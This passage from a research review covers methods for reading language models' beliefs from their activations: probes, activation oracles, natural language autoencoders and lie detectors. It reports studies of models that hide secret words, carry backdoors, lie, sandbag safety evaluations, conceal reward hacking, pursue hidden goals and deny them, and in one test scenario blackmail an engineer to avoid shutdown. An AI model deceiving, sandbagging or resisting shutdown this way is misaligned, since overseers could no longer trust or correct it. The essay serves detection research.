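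Boppana and colleagues say their probes read the model's "belief", but they trained the probes to predict the letter the model eventually wrote. If the model followed an instruction to answer wrongly, a probe that predicted its output perfectly would give the wrong letter, whatever the model believed. On ordinary exam questions, the model presumably writes the answer it believes is correct, so the experiment can't distinguish a belief about the answer from a plan to write a particular letter.

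A probe might also detect the option that the model is about to mention, which is more short-lived. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They probed the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. Their probe identified the upcoming name 96.6% of the time, but a probe trained on the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

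Han and colleagues then found the opposite in a setting closer to *Reasoning Theater*. They trained attention probes on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions and tested them on cases where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by 23. The first probe could read the final answer even before the reasoning had mentioned any option by letter, so it wasn't simply copying from the text. The model, task, tokens and type of probe all changed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues can't tell which change mattered.

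Copying is a more serious worry late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that during the first three-quarters of the reasoning, probes for a model's decision did about as well as a text-only baseline. The probes' AUROC jumped to 0.976 at the end, when the activations may contain information from the explanation the model has just written.

Han and colleagues also looked at 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong. The probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5% of the time. So it wasn't just detecting the correct option, but we would expect this result whether the probe was reading a mistaken belief or a plan to write the wrong letter.

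Forced answering shows what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning at a given point, without relying on a trained probe. If the forced answer matches the final one, the model didn't need the remaining reasoning to reach it, and the attention probe is less likely to be solving the question itself. But forced answering gives the model a little more computation, which may let it form an answer it didn't yet have. Stopping abruptly is also unusual for the model, and with the smaller DeepSeek models, forced answers were often less accurate than the probe. Most importantly, a forced answer is still an output, so agreement between the two methods can't show that the output expresses a belief.

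Models can settle on an output early even when it isn't a belief, so being able to read an answer early isn't enough to show that it is one. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a function that changes the volume. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Whether to call a tool is a choice of action, so it can't be true or false, although it may depend on beliefs, for instance about whether a suitable tool is available.

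Cox and colleagues' results fit belief somewhat better. They shuffled which option was "(A)" and which was "(B)", then trained the probe on what the options meant, so it couldn't succeed by predicting a letter. When they converted the direction for anachronisms into words, the top words included "impossible". They suggest that the probe finds a general concept, such as "implausible", which the model applies to the sentence. That looks more like a judgement about the sentence than a plan to write a particular letter. But the labels still came from the model's answers, so the same direction could represent the verdict the model will give.

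## Decoding propositions and answering questions about activations

Every probe so far tests for something researchers chose before training it. A truth probe can classify "Greg lives in Italy" as true or false only after somebody writes out that sentence, so it can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to test. Training a separate probe for each proposition soon becomes impractical. With 100 names and 100 countries, there are 10,000 propositions about who lives where, and Chalmers's goal of logging all of a system's important attitudes over time would involve far more.

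One early solution to this was to make the proposition an input to the probe. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tested this on two older language models, BART and T5, using texts that began by listing the contents of several beakers. The probe averaged the activations over the words about one beaker, compared the average with candidate descriptions such as "the second beaker has 2 green", and picked the best match as its prediction of what the beaker held at the end of the text. One probe could therefore handle every beaker and every colour, but researchers still had to list the candidates.

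### Propositional probes

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) assemble propositions from parts. Suppose a model reads "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru." One probe checks each token's activation for names, and another checks for countries. The probes find Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru, but they would find the same four if Greg lived in Peru and Laura in Italy.

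To match people with countries, Feng and colleagues look for a binding subspace, a set of directions along which two tokens have similar activations if the text connects them. They find it using second derivatives, which measure how changing one activation alters the effect of changing another. Suppose the subspace has two dimensions, with Greg at (1, 0), Laura at (0, 1), Italy at (0.9, 0.2) and Peru at (0.1, 0.8). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives a similarity for each pair:

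| | Italy | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Laura | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The output is LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Peru). This calculation multiplies numbers at one token by numbers at another, which an attention probe with a single query can't do.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They scored the probes with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of propositions found in both the text and the output by the number found in either. If a text contains four propositions and the probes output three of them plus a wrong one, the index is 3/5. The probes came within 10% of the model's score when it was asked directly.

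The decoded propositions still matched the text in three settings where the model's answers contradicted it. In the first, the prompt contained instructions meant to hijack the model. In the second, the model had been trained to have a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it encounters a certain trigger. In the third, gender stereotypes distorted the answers, as when a model reads that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist but then names Laura as the nurse.

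This is good evidence that a model can keep an accurate record of what it has read while writing something else. It is weaker evidence about belief, because the model would presumably connect Greg with Italy even if the text were a novel. The probes also have a small vocabulary. Feng and colleagues tested them in a closed world with a fixed list of relations and properties. Given "Greg has never lived in Italy", they might well output LivesIn(Greg, Italy), since the sentence still connects the two.

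Propositions are harder to decode when the facts in a text change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), models read about objects in seven boxes whose contents changed. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B's activation at the final token found no consistent record of what all the boxes held. The probes' accuracy may also be inflated, because most objects are absent from most boxes, so a probe that always answers "not present" would score well. If a model computes a box's contents only when they are needed, its activations never hold a complete set of beliefs for a decoder to read.

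### Concepts without propositions

Propositional probes need a researcher to choose the names, countries and relations. Sparse autoencoders don't. They learn to rebuild each activation as

$$h \approx b + a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + \dots + a_nd_n$$

where the $d_i$ are directions in a large dictionary that the autoencoder learns from the data, and nearly all of the weights $a_i$ are zero for any one activation. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet came from this method.

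The directions come without names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a person or another model names a direction by looking at the inputs where it is most active and writing down what they have in common. The name may not fit new inputs.

The result is a list of active concepts, which isn't yet a belief. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The list also doesn't show the model's attitude toward what it represents.

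### Decoders that answer in words

An English sentence can express negation, binding and attitude at once, which is one reason to train a language model to describe activations in words. Researchers first tried inserting an activation into an unmodified model and letting it continue the text, but such a model had not been trained to interpret activations from the middle of a network. According to Barez and colleagues, the next method, LatentQA, addresses this problem by training the decoder for the task.

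Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, train the decoder as follows:

1. They put an instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate, in front of an ordinary user message.
2. A GPT model writes questions and answers about the instruction, for example "What is the assistant's tone?"
3. They run the target model on the whole prompt and save activations from part of it.
4. They insert these activations into a copy of the target model, add the question, and fine-tune the copy to produce the known answer.

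The decoder never receives the instruction as text. In some examples it receives activations only from the user's message, so it has to detect the instruction's effects on those activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples and called the resulting decoders activation oracles. The training data included questions about instructions, seven classification tasks with questions such as "Is this statement true?", and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones it has activations for. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took the equivalent of only ten hours on one H100 chip.

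The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. Early in the oracle, its activation $h$ at the placeholder becomes

$$h' = h + \|h\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $v$ is the activation from the target model and $\|\cdot\|$ is length. If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 20), then $h'$ is (3, 9). Rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of any size, although it discards the length of $v$. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation because replacing $h$ outright, as Pan and colleagues did, made activations grow excessively during training.

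### Finding secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to withhold information. One test, based on the game Taboo, used 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The oracle had to name the word, which did not appear in the prompt. Its training had included no activations from any fine-tuned model.

The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction that the model followed without revealing it, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. A third test involved the user's gender, and in a fourth the oracle had to identify the kind of bad advice in a model's fine-tuning data. The oracle matched or beat every earlier internal method across the four tests. On three of them, it also matched or beat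 the best method of any kind, including simple tricks such as making the model complete a sentence that begins "The secret is".

Accuracy on the Taboo task varies widely between oracles and with the layer the activations come from. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that four oracles were right between 17% and 65% of the time. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% when the activations came from three-quarters of the way through the target model, but 6% when they came from halfway.

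Oracles have a clear advantage when researchers don't know in advance what they will want to ask, but a linear probe may be enough when they do. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles further on a set of narrow tasks, and the resulting oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

### Vague answers and invented ones

An oracle almost always produces an answer, whether or not the activation contains one. Torrielli and colleagues cite earlier tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Bauer and colleagues attribute part of this to the LatentQA training questions, many of which are about details that the activations may not contain. Training on these questions teaches the decoder to guess or stay vague.

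They replaced those questions with new ones about models' written reasoning. A language model split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the activations for that half. This change and three smaller ones raised the oracle's overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

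The new questions at first made hallucination worse, probably because errors are easier to detect in specific answers than in vague ones. The later changes raised the score on the hallucination test from 68.8% to 84.6%, but Bauer and colleagues say their oracles still hallucinate frequently.

A bad threshold can also make an oracle seem less informative than it is. The original oracle was right only half the time when asked whether a model was being sycophantic (telling users what they wanted to hear), because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases, and ranking the cases by that probability gave an AUROC of 0.83.

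We could tolerate the oracle's wrong answers if we had a reliable estimate of its confidence. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of estimating this confidence on the Taboo task, using 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information. For Qwen3.6-27B, the ratings were higher on average when the answer was wrong.

Repeating the question was a better test of an answer than the oracle's stated confidence. In one example, the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one. When it answered each question 20 times, the right answer made up 75% of its replies and the wrong one only 10%. Bauer and colleagues similarly kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

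The best method gave the oracle a list of 20 candidate words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. This raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it in the best case. Torrielli and colleagues explain that in free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right answer. But giving the oracle a fixed list of answers makes it a classifier again, which removes much of its appeal.

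### An oracle that learns to overlook a secret

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a model's activations made it worse at finding that model's secret. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, trained oracles on the activations of different copies, and asked the oracles to name the hidden words.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
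|---|---|---|
| the original model | 94% | 99% |
| a model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| a model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for target models that were trained only on the game and gave hints. When the target models had learned to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the gaps between them were smaller.

When the oracle, the richest decoder here, failed to name the word, linear probes could still find it in the oracle's own activations. Perhaps an oracle learns to ignore a word that is present in every training example, because the word never helps it choose between answers. In any case, an oracle's failure to mention something is poor evidence that the target model doesn't represent it.

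### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and for most of what an activation contains, nobody knows them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without. Their method uses two models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the original $h$. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

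$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from $\bar{h}$ and the reconstructions miss by 3, the FVE is 0.7.

Copies of the target can't do this at first, and the verbaliser produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by fine-tuning both models on summaries of the text that led to each activation, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then reward the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use. The finished autoencoders reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

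This training doesn't reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. But in early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose.

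The descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurred over several tokens was more likely to be true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and let the autoencoder use several layers and tokens. They also found that long training can make the autoencoder worse at some auditing tasks.

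Despite these errors, the descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations called the user a native Russian speaker long before the answer began, and in one case before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. These descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

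Another case looks more like a belief. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this account.

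### Does the model believe it is being tested?

Researchers especially want to know whether a model believes it is being tested, since it might behave better in tests than in real use. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

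Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that flagging 20% of responses doesn't mean the model gives a 20% probability to being in a test, so the rates aren't credences. In one scenario, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model openly mentioned a test in more responses than the method flagged. The relevant passage can easily fall outside the fifty tokens examined in a response thousands of tokens long.

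Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create a case with a known answer. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its response whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, and to leave any such suspicion out of its reasoning. They took activations from before the symbol appeared and asked an activation oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The oracle had been trained on the original model, so it had not learned what the symbol meant.

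It didn't consistently predict the symbol better than guessing would. Neither did ten linear probes or 22 versions of another method that converts activations into words, even though the model was relying on fairly obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

This result counts against the oracle only to the extent that the symbol marks a belief. With no special instructions, the model added the symbol to 90.8% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to none on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that tests whether models refuse. Before this training, the model had written that it suspected an evaluation on 14% of HarmBench prompts, so the symbol may have missed some cases. But when a system prompt stated that the model was in an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3%, so the symbol depends on more than the format of exam questions.

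The test may also have underused the oracle, since Donnelly and colleagues describe giving it a single activation with each question. Bauer and colleagues asked their original oracle another open-ended question, why a model was about to change its mind, and its answers improved from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received the last 50 activations instead of one. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, so their result doesn't directly contradict the findings on Opus 4.6.

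A deeper problem is that none of the oracle's training examples recorded what a model believed. It learned from facts about instructions, properties of texts and neighbouring tokens. When asked what a model believes, it has to extend its ordinary understanding of "believe" to activations, and we can't assume that it does so correctly just because it answers in fluent English.

### Reading or guessing?

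A decoder can also be right without reading the answer from the activation. Suppose we give it the activation over the full stop in "Paris is the capital of France." and ask whether the model believes the statement. If the decoder can recover the sentence from the activation, it can answer using what it learned about geography in training. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion. Since the decoder usually starts as a copy of the target model, its answers will match the target's on most statements, and will look like accurate readings of the activation.

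Small probes can memorise labels during training, but a decoder already knows a great deal before its training starts. Control tasks with random labels wouldn't expose this prior knowledge, because it helps the decoder only with real labels. The important question is whether the decoder conveys what *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) calls "privileged information", meaning information that somebody with only the text couldn't supply. Many tests can't show whether it does. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all five tests they used to track the autoencoders' training.

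The Taboo experiments are a good reply, because the secret word is in the target's weights and not in the oracle's. In some versions, though, the activations come from a reply that contains a hint, so the oracle might recover the hint and guess the word from it. Torrielli and colleagues avoided this by taking activations from the end of the user's request, before the model had written anything. Bersia and Gaintseva included unrelated conversations in their averages, and the oracle trained on the original model still named the exact word 94% of the time. These oracles must have been reading something from the activations, though a decoder that can read a secret may still guess when guessing is easier.

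Another check is to compare the decoder with a model that reads the text. When both were asked why a model was about to change its mind, the oracle with 50 activations did better than Qwen3-8B with the full text. This is encouraging, although another language model graded the answers, and Bauer and colleagues warn that such grades are noisy.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that autoencoders are less prone to guessing because they aren't asked questions. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could say yes because the question suggests it. A verbaliser that mentions Russian unprompted has no such cue. The verbaliser also receives only one activation at a time, which they speculate gives it less material for working out new conclusions.

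The reconstructor offers some protection too, since a claim unrelated to the activation shouldn't help to rebuild it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. A false claim can help if its theme is right, as when it names the wrong Korean chronicle but still indicates that the text is about Korean history.

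In one of their experiments, the verbaliser's own knowledge is hard to separate from the activation's content. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictional Oxford study listing biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training had taught the model to exploit those biases and conceal it. An AI agent with access to an autoencoder could discover this without seeing the training data, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text revealed individual biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

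But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the audited model, so information about the Oxford study could have come from its own weights rather than from the activations. The source doesn't matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it is essential to someone who wants to know what the activations represented while the model wrote a recipe. One result suggests that the activations did contribute. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which we wouldn't expect if the verbaliser were drawing only on its own weights.

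The clearest test is to give the target model a belief that the decoder lacks. Karvonen and colleagues came close to this when they fine-tuned biographical facts into a model and asked an oracle about them. The oracle recovered some facts that were absent from the text, so it can't have relied only on text inversion. But Torrielli and colleagues left this task out of their study because oracles answer so few of its questions correctly.

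## Linear and richer probes compared on lies and role-play

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so when a model lies, a probe for its beliefs and a probe for its output should disagree. This makes lies one of the best tests for belief probes. Many people also want such probes because a monitor that caught models lying would be useful whatever we decide about belief.

### Falsehoods, lies and deceptive intent

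A statement can be false without being a lie, and a model can deceive without writing anything false. The table lists some imagined cases.

| Situation | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe it is false? | Does the model mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad training data taught the model that the capital of France is Lyon, and it writes "Lyon" | yes | no | no |
| A user asks for wrong answers as a game, and a normal model writes "Lyon" | yes | yes | no |
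| The badly trained model writes "Paris" to trick the user | no | yes | yes |
| A model reports the half of a task it finished and leaves out the half it abandoned | no | no | yes |

A perfect detector of falsehoods would flag the first two rows, a perfect lie detector the middle two, and a perfect detector of deceptive intent the last two. Published probes are often named after one of these detectors but trained on data that fits another.

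In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly supports it, the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. If the evidence is in the conversation, anyone who reads the transcript can spot the lie. The other two cases tell us more about belief, because the same words can be a lie from one model and honest from another.

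### Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions

Much of the recent work starts from a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to be honest or dishonest, then presented the same simple fact as the model's own reply in both cases. They trained a logistic probe to tell from the activations which instruction came before the fact. They then tested the probe on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation, where its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

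These are very good results for a linear probe with such simple training data. But the labels record only which instruction the model received, so the probe had no examples of the model writing something it believed to be false. The probe also ignored the last five tokens of each fact, so in a sentence like "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", it stopped before the sentence was clearly true or false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such probes detect an intention to deceive. They may detect something broader, since earlier studies found that they also flag fiction and harmless role-play.

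Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

They then tested probes on ten data sets of deceptive and honest responses. With the original pair of instructions, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.689. With the best single replacement, which they chose on separate data, the average was 0.721. Picking the best pair for each data set, from a list written for different types of deception, raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 is optimistic because they picked those pairs using the test results, though experiments on synthetic data suggest that people could match probes to types of deception in advance.

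On deliberate underperformance, the original instructions scored only 0.518 with Gemma 2 9B, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported more than 0.96 with the larger Llama model. The higher score may depend on the model.

A linear probe can separate the responses within a single data set. When Natarajan and colleagues trained linear probes on part of each test set, the AUROC on the rest was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets. The difficulty is therefore in transferring from one kind of deception to another. The scores don't show that the activations contain a general signal for lying, because each probe could have used any quirk of its data set.

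### Do nonlinear probes transfer better?

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared several kinds of probe on four kinds of lie. Their training data included a thousand examples from a collection of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. In the test data, models:

- claimed something about themselves that they didn't believe, such as being human
- denied knowing a user's gender after training to keep it secret
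- chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects
- denied having dangerous knowledge that they had shown elsewhere

The table gives the AUROCs for probes on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column averages these with those from an earlier layer. The two-dimensional probe uses the truth and polarity directions of Bürger and colleagues. The quadratic probe also multiplies pairs of numbers in the activation.

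| Probe | False self-description | Secret gender | Wrong choices | Denied knowledge | Average, both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Two-dimensional | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Logistic, trained on the same kind of lie | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

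The nonlinear probe did worse than the logistic one on average, and the two-dimensional probe's lead of 0.01 is too small to mean much. Changing the training data made a far larger difference than changing the probe. But the comparison with the last row isn't quite fair, because that probe used activations from after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", while the others averaged over the response.

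Although the averages were near 0.5, the logistic probe's AUROC on denials of dangerous knowledge was 0.13, so it usually scored the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to plain fabrications, so the same direction would mean "lie" in one setting and "honest" in the other. A simpler possibility is that the probe had partly learned to detect misbehaviour, whereas denying dangerous knowledge is roughly what the model's safety training rewards.

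With Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe did score higher than the logistic one, at 0.54 against 0.49. Much of the gain came from the denials, where the score on ordinary activations rose from 0.35 with the logistic probe to 0.54 with the quadratic one, an improvement from ranking lies backwards to roughly guessing. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise. More variety in the training lies did not help either, since a mixture of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions was never the best training set for the logistic probe.

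### Capacity and span

A probe can become richer by computing more complicated functions or by reading more of the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained four probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, most of which ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

Their linear probe and a small neural network read only the last token. Both use a separate probe for each of six layers and an average over the layers that worked. The other two probes read all the tokens of the final exchange and combine the six layers. One compresses the activations and measures how the compressed numbers vary together across tokens. The other is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers.

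In the main test, AI agents carried out an ordinary task while following a hidden instruction to do something else as well. After each action, Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They inserted "Yes" and "No" as answers in turn, and used the difference between the probe's two scores. On the larger models, the four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of each other, with one exception, Kimi K3:

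| Probe | Capacity | Tokens read | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | low | last only | 0.89 |
| Neural network | higher | last only | 0.94 |
| Compressed activations | medium | many | 0.98 |
| Small transformer | high | many | 0.98 |

On Kimi K3, extra capacity alone added 0.05. Reading more tokens and combining layers added another 0.04 over the neural network. Among the probes that did both, the transformer's greater capacity brought no further gain. This suggests that the range of tokens and layers a probe reads matters at least as much as its capacity, but the experiment can't fully separate the two because it had no purely linear probe that read the wider range.

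Model size and the amount of training data mattered more consistently. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family, and probes on the three largest models were still improving when the training data reached its full size. So with enough varied data and a capable model, a linear probe on one token usually does nearly as well as any other probe.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on this test, against 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agent's actions as text. The probe had an advantage because the hidden instruction in the agent's prompt could affect the agent's activations, while the text monitor had no access to that prompt. The researchers reduced this advantage by counting an agent's steps as honest until it began the hidden task. Still, a probe could succeed by using a mismatch between the agent's actions and its instructions, without detecting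 any settled belief.

Their tests on hidden goals come closer to measuring belief. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two versions denied the same goal, but only one of them had it. The transformer probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although the transcripts had the same structure. The AUROC for distinguishing a version's false denials of its own goal from true denials of other goals was 0.904 to 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

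### Training data that cannot distinguish truth from the expected answer

Even a probe with a perfect validation score may have learned the wrong property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the secret and a rival the opposite number.

| Secret | Speaker | Answer the game calls for |
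|---|---|---|
| 1 | ally | 1 |
| 0 | ally | 0 |
| 1 | rival | 0 |
| 0 | rival | 1 |

If we train a probe only on conversations with allies, the secret and the expected answer are always the same. The labels can't determine which one the probe should learn. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the same probe's AUROCs must satisfy

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{secret}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

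A probe that perfectly tracks the expected answer will therefore look like the worst possible truth probe.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, linear probes trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret when tested on rivals. Linear probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it from linear probes.

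Some of the improvement may come from having more training data rather than from separating the two labels, because the second set of probes had about twice as many training examples. Training them also required labelled lies, which may not be available for a model that nobody has caught lying.

Using only linear probes helps here. In principle, we could work out the secret from the expected answer and the speaker, by reversing the answer whenever the speaker is a rival. A neural network probe could do this itself, but a linear probe can't, as in the Paris example with "not". The linear probe's success therefore shows that the activations also carry the secret in some form other than the expected answer and the speaker.

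That form may just be a copy of the prompt, which states the secret outright. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the number by comparing the lengths of two queues. A linear probe trained on both allies and rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it wasn't reading a simple copy. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version, so we don't have this result for a consistent liar that has to infer the truth.

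Testing a probe on additional honest answers wouldn't reveal the problem. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under one prompt. The first had been trained under that prompt and the second under a different one. Both scored perfectly on conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

### Models that play characters with false views

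When a model plays a flat-earther, a probe could look for the model's belief or the character's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's "default belief", meaning what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model that says the Earth is flat is lying even if it is faithfully playing its part. The paper gives a safety reason for this choice, which is that the user receives the same misinformation whether or not the model is playing a role. A probe that reports a belief in a flat Earth has therefore failed by this definition, though someone interested in the character's beliefs could reasonably count that as a success.

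They collected 8,916 responses from three models with up to 70 billion parameters. The 15 characters included an astrologer, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. At first, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, they also placed both answers after the character's prompt.

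In another test, the probe had to compare a correct answer that disobeyed an instruction with a wrong answer that obeyed it. The model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes, all of which are linear.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
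|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions that demand wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Several of the eight earlier probes scored below chance when the true and false answers shared a prompt. On the bracket test, all but one ranked the wrong answer that followed instructions above the correct one. The exception also ranked answers backwards on many ordinary tests.

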